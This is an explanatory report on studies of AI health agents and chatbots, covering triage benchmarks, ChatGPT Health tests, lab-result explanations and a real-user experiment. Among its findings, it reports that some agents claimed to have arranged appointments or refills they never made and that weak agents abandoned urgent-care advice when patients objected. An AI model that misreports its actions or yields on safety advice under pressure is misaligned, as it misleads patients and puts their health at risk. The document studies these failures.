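| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 4.25 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.22 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 4.20 | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 4.16 | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 3.78 | 91% | 89% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.71 | 94% | 95% | 36% |
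| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.63 | 91% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 3.45 | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 3.40 | 79% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | 3.10 | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The two models that served as judges also ranked first and second. Models may favor text that resembles their own, which is one reason the team used judges from two companies. The gap between first and second is too small to matter, but the judges' possible bias makes their larger lead over Google's models a little less certain.

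The four strongest models failed on safety or workflow accuracy in 1–3% of conversations. Models failed more often on triage. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on triage in about 12% of its 1,200 conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in nearly two thirds, although it passed 94% on safety.

All ten models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. In most of their triage failures, they carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms, even when the patient had several illnesses or took many drugs. Expecting them to ask every time is a demanding standard, since staff in ordinary clinics also approve many requests from a written protocol. But an agent can easily ask, and the answer may reveal a problem that is not in the record.

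#### The same request, handled in two ways

Vatanparvar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical agents that receive the same request. Agent A books the appointment correctly but never asks how severe the symptoms are. Agent B asks first, spots a risk from the patient's medication and arranges an urgent remote visit. Both get the same workflow score because their tool calls are equally correct, but Agent A scores low on safety and triage.

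One of the benchmark's sample cases shows how this could happen with a prescription. A 27-year-old man with diabetes and moderate kidney disease takes lisinopril. For three weeks he has also taken ibuprofen daily for back pain. Ibuprofen can damage his kidneys, especially in combination with lisinopril. He is passing less urine and his ankles are swelling. The agent can see both drugs on his medication list, but it learns about these symptoms only if he mentions them.

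Suppose he asks for more ibuprofen. He has one refill left, so the refill tool would accept the request. An agent like Agent A would complete the task by submitting the request and confirming the pharmacy. An agent like Agent B would ask how often he takes the tablets and whether anything has changed, then get him to a clinician quickly.

The overall score could hide this failure. If the judges gave the first agent 2 for safety and triage, 3 for helpfulness and 4 for everything else, its overall score would be 3.0 under the benchmark's weights, which count safety most. The team warns against using the overall score to decide whether an agent is safe.

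#### Other typical failures

In the most common safety failure, agents recognised that a patient was suicidal but did not give the number of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. This omission also caused almost all of the strongest models' rare safety scores of 1. A company could largely prevent it with ordinary software that adds the number to the conversation, as long as the software recognises the crisis.

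Agents built on weaker models also reported actions they had not taken. The one built on Qwen3-Next-80B often said it had arranged appointments or refills when it had not run any tool. Agents built on the strongest models did not do this, but they did not always check what a tool returned. Some Claude-based agents repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on July 2 when the agents had booked it for July 3.

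Some agents, particularly the one built on Qwen3-Next-80B, gave unqualified drug instructions, such as telling a patient to stop methotrexate (a drug that suppresses the immune system) right away. The scoring guide requires agents to present such advice as information to confirm with a provider. An agent that says "take acetaminophen instead of ibuprofen" without that caveat can score at most 3 for safety, even though the advice may be good. The safety score therefore partly measures how far an agent defers to clinicians.

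An agent's performance also depended on the patient's personality. Skeptical, stoic and terse patients volunteered less information, and every model's triage scores fell with them. GPT-5.5's average triage score varied by 0.79 points between personality types. Some of the weakest agents correctly recommended urgent care but backed down when the patient objected.

#### Changing the agent instead of the model

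The team also built a redesigned agent that asks complex patients a few clinical questions before acting, whatever they request. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36 and the overall score from 4.25 to 4.45. Workflow accuracy and conversational quality fell slightly.

This suggests that a company can fix much of the problem without waiting for a better model. But the team designed the agent around weaknesses found with PatientAgentBench and then tested it on the same benchmark, so the gain with real patients could be smaller. Amazon also stands to benefit from this result, since it builds its product around models in this way.

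Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the test, so the best current agents can probably do more than the table shows. However, a consumer product may not run on its maker's strongest model.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of a consumer product was run on ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it in January. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab values. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, mentioned an obstacle to care such as insurance, or added a remark such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious.

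For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

ChatGPT under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 64 answers (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. The 64 answers came from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of a case, ChatGPT mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

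In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT's 128 answers under-triaged the case. The 52% therefore shows a weakness with illnesses that become emergencies as they progress, and is not an estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT misses in general.

ChatGPT also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of answers about patients who only needed to stay at home, though it never told them to go to the emergency department.

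A missing suicide warning is more worrying for products that read medical records. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with the crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none when they added normal blood results, although the patient's risk of suicide was the same. Health agents routinely add lab results to a model's input, so the extra information that improves other answers could suppress a warning.

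#### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that people normally answer follow-up questions in ChatGPT Health, and that OpenAI was still improving the product's safety before releasing it more widely.

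A replication by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, supports part of this objection. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

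| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency answers under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 21% |

The same models thus appeared to miss from a sixth to half of the emergencies. When answering in free text, they typically told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check their glucose and ketones (acids that build up without enough insulin) immediately and get seen that day. They also told the patient to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. Two AI models graded the answers on the main recommendation alone, so they often counted this advice as a visit within 24–48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of these answers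 considered them safe.

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a lettered answer, but in all 25 runs when it answered in free text.

The replication shows that the 52% figure is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT endangers people, but not that the advice was good enough. Advice to "get seen today" may not help someone who reads it at ten at night, when the local clinics are closed. The models also under-triaged the asthma case that omitted test results in most runs of every format, and the reviewing physician doubted that the emergency department was the only right answer. Part of the dispute is therefore a disagreement between doctors about the right answer, which changing the test format cannot settle.

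About 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Neither study let the patient reply. In a real conversation, a chatbot could do better if the patient answers accurately, or worse if the patient stops reading after the reassuring part.

#### Later models

Ramaswamy's team tested gpt-5-mini, a small model, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. In July, OpenAI reported that later models recommended emergency care in more than 99% of cases that needed it.

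Outside tests of later models show lower success rates on difficult cases. In November, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported results for written questions about breathing problems. Among 50 answers to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With so few answers, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could easily be half or twice the measured 8%.

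Chatbots' advice for people in crisis is also still often incomplete. *Large language models for late-life depression*, published in September, examined 30 crisis answers from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT gave 12 complete answers, Gemini 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 4. An incomplete answer can still contain the most important advice, so these figures don't show how many answers would have failed someone in crisis.

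### Unsafe answers to short questions

Many people ask a chatbot about their health in a single sentence and leave out facts that a doctor would want. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested such questions on four chatbots. The study appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, but almost all of the chatbots' answers date from late 2024.

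The team used 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and children's health, most of them drawn from common web searches. They entered each question into the chatbots without further instructions and collected 888 answers. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was as good as one from a specialist. They marked an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who followed it.

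| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude's and Llama's rates |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama (mostly version 3.1) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common problem was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. Several answers recommended water for a constipated or ill child without asking the child's age, although water can be fatal to young babies. When someone asked how to lower their blood pressure quickly, Gemini suggested foods rich in potassium. That may be sensible for many people but is dangerous for some patients with kidney disease or on certain drugs. It would also be bad advice for the woman in the earlier example, whose potassium is already high.

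An agent with her medication list would know that she takes lisinopril and could avoid this mistake. In this respect, the results may understate how well current health agents perform. Stronger models have also replaced all four chatbots, so the percentages mainly show how those chatbots performed in 2024.

Only one physician judged each answer, so the study did not measure how often a second would have agreed. The team chose questions that asked for advice because wrong answers to these are the most dangerous, so the rates do not apply to health questions in general. Draelos and colleagues expected doctors to give unsafe answers much less than 5% of the time, since doctors know the patient and can see the chart, but the team did not test any doctors. A doctor who had only the same one-line question might also give an unsafe answer.

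### Doctronic's comparison with clinicians

Doctronic, whose system recommends prescription renewals in Utah, has compared its AI with clinicians using real patients' records from 500 consecutive urgent care visits by video or phone. A language model, blinded to which were the AI's, compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', and human experts reviewed the results.

According to Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the clinician's diagnosis was among the AI's four most likely in 95.4%. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of visits. The company also reports that the AI never invented a symptom or diagnosis.

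The AI's top diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 95 visits, but their treatment plans differed in only 4. So in at least 91 visits, the diagnoses differed but the plans matched. This is plausible in urgent care, where rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many minor infections. It also means that a high rate of matching treatment plans is easier to achieve than it sounds.

These results do not show that the AI can renew prescriptions safely. Urgent care patients usually have a new complaint and describe the symptoms that matter. A patient renewing a prescription may feel well, and the decision may depend instead on a blood pressure reading, a potassium level or another doctor's instruction to stop the drug. Urgent care visits rarely test whether software would check for these.

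A match with the chart also shows only that the AI and the clinician agreed. If neither knew about the woman's potassium result, both would approve her lisinopril, and researchers would count the match as a success. To find such errors, they would have to follow patients after the decision or give independent reviewers a more complete record.

High agreement is easy to reach when most requests are safe. Suppose 990 of 1,000 renewal requests should be approved. A program that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but miss all ten dangerous requests. A useful test would include many requests that a doctor should refuse and report how many of those the software stopped.

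Five hundred visits are also too few to rule out rare errors. Even with no invented symptoms or diagnoses in the sample, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 100,000 visits would produce about 600 such errors.

### What simulations can measure

Simulated tests are good at isolating causes. For example, one test showed that adding normal blood results to an otherwise identical case could make ChatGPT's crisis banner disappear, which would be nearly impossible to establish from live conversations. A company can also rerun the same cases after each update to see whether an agent has become worse. This is practical even when updates come every few weeks, because AI models can evaluate thousands of conversations and tool logs.

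It is hard to estimate from such tests how often patients come to harm, partly because simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones. PatientAgentBench's patient model is instructed to accept partly helpful suggestions and choose among the options offered, and its personality never changes, although clinicians rated the benchmark's profiles 4.91 out of 5 for realism and its conversations 4.78. Real people give up, misunderstand and become more frightened as they talk. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with real users, as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice.

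Simulated patients also have consistent histories. In PatientAgentBench, one model writes the profile and the story together, whereas real records contradict each other and leave things out. Researchers could recreate the potassium case by putting the result in another clinic's record that neither the patient nor the agent could see. An agent would pass only if it refused to proceed without a recent blood test.

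A model judge may also approve an agent's mistake if both learned the same outdated medical advice. Using judges from two companies reduces this risk only if their models learned different things. Clinicians can check a sample, but they often disagree about how much an agent should ask, so no judge could match all of them.

None of these tests includes the clinician who receives an agent's request. In PatientAgentBench, a new prescription request ends with the patient's record showing it as awaiting review. A One Medical clinician who gets a request from Amazon's real agent might ask the questions the agent skipped or approve it in seconds. The triage failures in the benchmark could therefore lead to very few bad prescriptions or to many, depending on how carefully clinicians review the requests.

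## Studies of AI explanations of laboratory results

Explanations of blood tests usually reach patients without the review that prescription renewal requests get. So a wrong explanation can lead a patient to ignore a dangerous result (false reassurance) or seek care for a harmless one (false alarm). Researchers have mostly tested language models on laboratory questions written in a clinician's wording, and have rarely studied what patients did after reading the answers.

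### What interpreting a result requires

The first thing to check is the unit. A blood glucose of 6 is normal after a meal in millimoles per litre, the unit used in Britain, but would be a life-threatening emergency in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit.

A reference range usually covers the results of 95% of healthy people, and each laboratory prints its own. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, notes that laboratory reports often contain information that depends on the method or instrument. A range from another laboratory or a website may therefore not apply to a patient's result.

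A patient's earlier results can matter more than the normal range. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. If it rises from 0.7 to 1.1 milligrams per decilitre, both values may count as normal, but the kidneys could be filtering about a third less than before.

The same result can also have several causes. The woman's potassium of 5.8 could come from her lisinopril, failing kidneys or red cells that burst in the tube. To tell these apart, someone needs her drug list, her kidney results and probably a second sample. They also have to judge how soon she needs that sample. A slightly low vitamin D can wait for the next appointment, but a potassium of 5.8 in someone taking lisinopril needs prompt attention.

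### Why a flag is weak evidence

The reference range covers 95% of healthy people, so on any single test 5% of them get a flag, often printed as an H or an L. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that every result falls within its range is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one flag is about 64%.

The true figure is somewhat lower because real tests are not fully independent. Haemoglobin and red cell count, for example, tend to rise and fall together. Still, a tool that told everyone with a flagged result to see a doctor could alarm a large share of its healthy users.

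A positive result on a test for a specific disease can also be weak evidence if the disease is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15%, are correct.

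This figure depends heavily on why the test was ordered. If a doctor orders it only for patients with typical symptoms, perhaps 30% of them have the condition. Then 2,700 of 3,050 positive results (89%) are correct. A negative result is less reassuring in this group, because about 4% of the patients who test negative have the condition, compared with 0.1% in the first group. A model given only the result lacks the information to determine which group the patient belongs to.

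### When the model supplies the range

People who type a result into a chatbot often leave out the reference range, so the model has to supply one from its training. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) tested how consistently three OpenAI models supply these ranges. They sent 726,000 requests for the normal limits of various blood tests, always for a 30-year-old man or woman of the same height and weight.

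For the typical test, the upper limit had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 16% across answers, and the lower limit about 26%. If the upper limit for potassium varied by 16% around 5.0, it would often fall between 4.2 and 5.8, and the woman's result would sometimes look normal. The potassium limit probably varied less than this, because the models were most consistent on well-standardised tests. They were least consistent on tests such as some tumour markers.

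Some individual errors were much larger. For the transplant drug cyclosporin, one answer multiplied the usual range of 50–200 nanograms per millilitre by the patient's weight, giving 3,500–14,000. Another gave plausible numbers but the wrong unit for haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells.

The measured variation is probably an underestimate. Meyer and colleagues left out 75 tests, which accounted for more than half of the requests, because the models did not write the units consistently. Some of these inconsistencies were trivial, such as "liter" versus "litre".

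The newest model in the study, GPT-4o (2024), gave upper limits that were nearly four times as consistent as those of the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current models are probably better still. Meyer and colleagues recommend training chatbots to refuse to interpret a result without a range, which seems sensible. They also recommend restricting chatbots to professional use for now, but that goes too far for products that read the laboratory's own report, which prints the range next to the value.

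#### Google's liver test summaries

In January 2026, the Guardian found misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. A reader could compare their result with the wrong range and mistakenly conclude that they were healthy.

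Google then removed its AI summaries for two searches about the normal range for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. Blocking particular phrases is a weak fix because people can word the same question in many ways.

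### Accuracy with a full report

Models do much better when they get the values, the reference ranges and some history. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026) used blood counts from 100 patients with blood diseases at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. Each model also received the patient's symptoms, examination findings and the doctor's initial suspicion. GPT-5's first diagnosis matched the patient's final diagnosis in 93 cases, DeepSeek R1's in 92 and Grok 4's in 89.

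The researchers then removed the doctor's suspicion and kept everything else. GPT-5 matched in 79 cases, DeepSeek R1 in 77 and Grok 4 in 72. GPT-5's misses tripled from 7 to 21, so part of its original score depended on the doctor's suspicion. A patient who uploads only a page of numbers gives the model even less information than it had in this harder version of the test.

Four laboratory physicians also looked for errors in the rest of each answer. GPT-5 invented facts 12 times when explaining the blood-counting machine's printed warnings. Grok 4 invented nothing, but nine times it gave generic advice that did not fit the patient's results. All three models sometimes inferred a disease from a single abnormal value.

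The study cannot show how often the models would alarm healthy people, because the researchers excluded normal blood counts and chose cases with characteristic abnormalities. Of the 100 patients, 22 had acute leukaemia. A model that flagged serious disease in every patient would have done well in this study, but would raise many false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of results. They gave 100 cases from a medical textbook to three chatbots through the websites that consumers use. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

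| Model | Diagnosis fully correct | Clearly unsafe or against guidelines | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 88% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 4% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 5% | 94% |

These results are strong, but each model was tested on only 100 cases. The true rate of unsafe advice could be about 0.2% to 7% for ChatGPT and about 2% to 11% for DeepSeek, so how the three models rank on safety is uncertain. The models may also have seen the textbook during training. Only 32 cases came from the book's section on chemistry, immunology and genetics; the others concerned tissue samples, blood diseases and infections.

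The threshold for "unsafe" was also high. Ulutaş and Pekmezci explain that an answer without a safety flag could still recommend too many tests or send the patient to a doctor too late. These errors are subtler forms of false alarm and false reassurance.

AI systems have nevertheless improved greatly since the first chatbots. *Aplicaciones y retos de ChatGPT en la medicina de laboratorio*, a review in Spanish, describes an early test in which ChatGPT answered 50.7% of 65 laboratory medicine questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading information in 16.9%. The 2026 scores come from different questions, so the results can be compared only roughly.

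#### How the question is worded

In both 2026 studies, the researchers wrote their prompts for professionals. The Hangzhou team told the models to act as an experienced laboratory expert and forbade disclaimers, while Ulutaş and Pekmezci asked for reasoning suitable for a senior trainee doctor. Patients seldom write such prompts. In an experiment reported by KFF Health News, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did well on patients' questions about a clinical note, but their answers became more accurate when the user told them to take the role of a clinician and asked one question at a time.

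A worried or hopeful patient may also ask a question that assumes a conclusion, such as which foods will bring down a potassium level that needs a repeat test tonight. Athni warns that language models often fail to redirect problematic questions. A model may answer this one with a good list of foods and never mention the repeat test.

### False reassurance or false alarm

Few studies count overestimates and missed emergencies separately, so it is hard to tell which is more common. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found a 31% tendency to overestimate in ChatGPT's answers to laboratory questions, which they say could burden patients and the health system. Overestimates are less harmful than missed emergencies, but they lead to extra appointments, repeat tests and sometimes invasive procedures.

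*The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* summarises an assessment of early versions of ChatGPT by a working group of Europe's federation of laboratory medicine. The group found the chatbot's interpretations broadly correct. But ChatGPT overlooked that a raised level of the liver enzyme GGT does not prove liver damage, which could alarm patients unnecessarily. It also overlooked that a normal mix of white cells does not guarantee a healthy immune system, which could falsely reassure them.

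A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it has made an error. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested explanations of scan reports by older models. The models were accurate on 98% of factual tasks but only 82% of those that required interpretation. They usually rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 even when they made an error serious enough to affect safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 61.5% of these errors, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% and Grok for all of them.

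Some products, including Amazon's Health AI, hand a conversation to a clinician when the software is uncertain. A product that judged uncertainty by these models' stated confidence would have sent most of their dangerous errors straight to the patient. Amazon may measure uncertainty better, and newer models may judge their own confidence more accurately.

A more informative study would mix results from healthy and sick people in realistic proportions and have clinicians judge whether each explanation made the result sound more or less serious than it was. It would also need enough urgent results to measure false reassurance, since a sample of 100 ordinary blood tests might contain none.

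### Explanations that a clinician approves

At Stanford's hospital system, a language model drafts a comment for the patient when a lab result arrives. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a physician reviews every draft and edits it if necessary before sending it.

Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed primary care clinicians who used the tool in early 2025, when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 93 who replied, 72% found it useful for laboratory results, and the same share thought it improved their explanations. They estimated it saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result. Another 151 clinicians who had tried the tool at least once did not reply, and they may have liked it less.

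The clinicians complained most about accuracy. Of 16 written comments about it, 13 were negative, and some respondents said the drafts left out laboratory values, including important ones. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because every sentence in the draft can be true. If a draft covers cholesterol and blood sugar but skips potassium, the clinician will notice only by comparing it with the full list of results, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

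One clinician found the tool especially useful when covering a colleague's inbox, which is also when the reviewer is least likely to know why the colleague ordered the test. Some respondents asked for drafts that draw on recent visit notes, which might give the reason.

Shah and colleagues did not measure how many drafts contained errors, how many of those drafts clinicians corrected, or what patients thought of the comments. The study shows that many clinicians are willing to work this way, but not how much safer their approval makes the explanations.

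### What patients understand and do

Many patients get a result with no explanation. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* found that this often leads to confusion, misreading or anxiety. Older patients and those with less education or weaker English are less likely to look at their results online. An imperfect explanation could therefore be better than none for many people.

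Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, let 131 patients at UC San Diego Health ask an AI assistant about their own results. The assistant ran on an OpenAI model in a test version of MyChart, a widely used patient portal. Patients gave it 81 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Patients without a college degree were more likely to say they would reuse it, though they made up only 18% of participants.

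The accuracy of the answers is unknown because the team checked some at the start but did not log the conversations or review them systematically for errors. Patients may rate a clear, friendly but wrong explanation as highly as a correct one.

The answer a patient gets can depend on whether they know what to ask. In one example, a patient with several colon polyps asked how worried to be about them. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that the harmless tissue type of one polyp was reassuring, but that its size still called for continued surveillance. They suggest that patients may need coaching on what to ask. It would be safer if the assistant raised the need for follow-up without being asked.

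The assistant's instructions also required it to use only the test results provided and never invent any. This should reduce made-up values, but an assistant that followed the instruction literally would explain a potassium of 5.8 without considering that the patient takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium.

Epic, the software's maker, has since added a much larger testing process. The company simulates thousands of conversations with invented patients, uses an AI to grade the answers for quality and safety, and periodically has people check the AI's grading.

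#### Evidence from scans

The best experiments on patients' understanding are about scans. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, researchers randomly assigned 803 people to read either an original report or an AI-simplified one. Those who read the simplified version understood the report better, and their anxiety did not change meaningfully. Most participants had a university degree, so people who have more trouble with medical language might respond differently.

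A University of Sheffield review covers 38 studies and more than 12,000 simplified scan reports. According to Eastern Eye's *AI could make medical scan reports twice as easy for patients*, readers found the simplified reports almost twice as easy to understand, and about 1% of them contained errors, including wrong diagnoses.

That 1% probably does not carry over to blood tests. A radiology report already contains the radiologist's interpretation, so the model only has to put it into simpler words. A blood report is mostly numbers, which the model has to interpret itself. The older models in the radiology study above did far worse at interpreting than at stating facts.

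There seems to be no comparable randomised trial for laboratory results, and hardly any evidence on what patients do after reading an explanation. Scientific American describes a 77-year-old woman who asked Claude about a scan and felt better prepared for her appointment. At Stanford, one clinician used the AI drafts less because patients replied with more questions. A hospital could measure both reactions by giving the explanations to a random half of its portal users, then comparing the two groups' messages, missed follow-up tests and emergency visits over the next month.

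### Explanations in consumer products

Laboratories now offer explanations directly. In March, Quest Diagnostics (2026) launched its AI Companion, which is based on Google's Gemini models, for all adult users of its free patient portal. It can analyse up to five years of a person's Quest results, so it has the printed ranges and the trend. It would miss the woman's potassium result if the urgent care clinic had used another laboratory. Quest says the tool is for education only and that patients should not start, stop or change treatment because of it. Quest does not describe any clinician checking the answers.

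Its competitor Labcorp followed in May with an app that uses OpenAI's models. Fierce Biotech's *Labcorp joins lab results personalization push with ‘MyLabcorp’ AI app* (2026) also reports a Labcorp survey in which 41% of consumers used AI to interpret laboratory results. That is about twice the share Pew found among US adults, so Labcorp's respondents may have been keener on AI, or the question may have been different.

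#### Amazon's Health Insights

In February 2026, Amazon One Medical introduced Health Insights, a trial feature for its members. It analyses more than 50 biomarkers (measurable signs of health) from routine blood tests and groups them under headings such as heart health and metabolism. After completing a short questionnaire, members get a "wellness score", an analysis of each biomarker and advice on food, exercise, stress and sleep, with scientific references.

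Lifeforce, a company that sells biomarker testing and coaching, supplies the analysis. Amazon does not say whether a language model produces it. Members can ask Health AI follow-up questions. To qualify, they must be over 18, have a blood test on file from the past year and not have certain conditions that need specialised guidance. The last rule is sensible because standard advice is most likely to be wrong for these patients.

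One Medical providers still review all laboratory results under their usual procedures, so a member with a potassium of 5.8 should hear from a clinician even if the software's explanation understates the problem. But Amazon promises a review of the results, not of the software's explanation, so a provider could read the potassium correctly and never see the explanation the member received.

Combining results into a wellness score could prevent a lot of needless worry, since a healthy person who takes 50 independent tests would have a 92% chance of at least one flag. But the score could also hide one dangerous value among many good ones. If it were a simple average of 50 equally weighted results on a 100-point scale, a single terrible result could lower it by only two points. Amazon's announcement does not give the formula, which may well treat dangerous values differently.

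#### A result uploaded to a general assistant

When someone uploads the same report to ChatGPT or Claude, the clinician who ordered the test still receives the result as usual but does not see the assistant's explanation. Someone who bought the test themselves may have no regular doctor expecting the result.

| Form of explanation | Information available | Who reviews the result | Who reviews the explanation |
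|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's drafted comments | The new result and earlier ones | The patient's clinician or a covering colleague | The same clinician, before sending it |
| Amazon Health Insights | More than 50 biomarkers and a questionnaire | A One Medical provider | Amazon describes no review of individual explanations |
| Quest AI Companion | Up to five years of Quest results | The clinician who ordered the test | Quest describes no clinician review |
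| Report uploaded to a general assistant | Whatever the patient uploads or connects | The clinician who ordered the test, if the patient has one | Nobody, unless the patient shows it to a clinician |

There is little public evidence on how well the deployed products explain results. Neither Quest nor Amazon gave an error rate when it launched its feature, and the most detailed outside trial of an assistant with access to a full medical record comes from one journalist. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data and then connected his medical records. He asked it to grade his heart health from A to F.

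ChatGPT first gave him an F, based on the watch data alone, and then a D once it had his records. His doctor considered his risk of a heart attack very low. When he repeated the question, ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B-minus. ChatGPT sometimes failed to use his age and sex, and sometimes left out his recent blood tests although it had access to them.

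The low grades were false alarms, and the columnist's doctor corrected them. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who reviewed the output, said such randomness could also reassure people who are ill. Neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk factor for heart disease that the columnist's doctor decided to check.

OpenAI told the columnist that it could not reproduce the wide swings, though ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. It was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release, which came in July with newer models. One person's experience in January is weak evidence of how often this happened to others or whether it still does. OpenAI could easily measure this by running the same few hundred records through the product many times and publishing how often the advice changed.

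## Experiments and clinic studies with real people

Unlike simulated patients, real people may not answer an agent's questions or take in everything it writes. In 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford ran a randomised experiment on how well language models help members of the public judge a medical problem. Nature Medicine published the results in February 2026.

### The Oxford experiment

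Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online panel. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in one or two of them. They chose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

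The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers per group. An action counted as correct if it matched the doctors' unanimous choice, and a condition counted as relevant if it was on a list that four other doctors drew up.

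The team also gave the models the full text of each scenario, to see how well they did without a human user.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant lists one afterwards | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |
| Model alone recommends the right action | 65% | 49% | 56% |
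| Participant chooses the right action | Under 45% | Under 45% | Under 45% |

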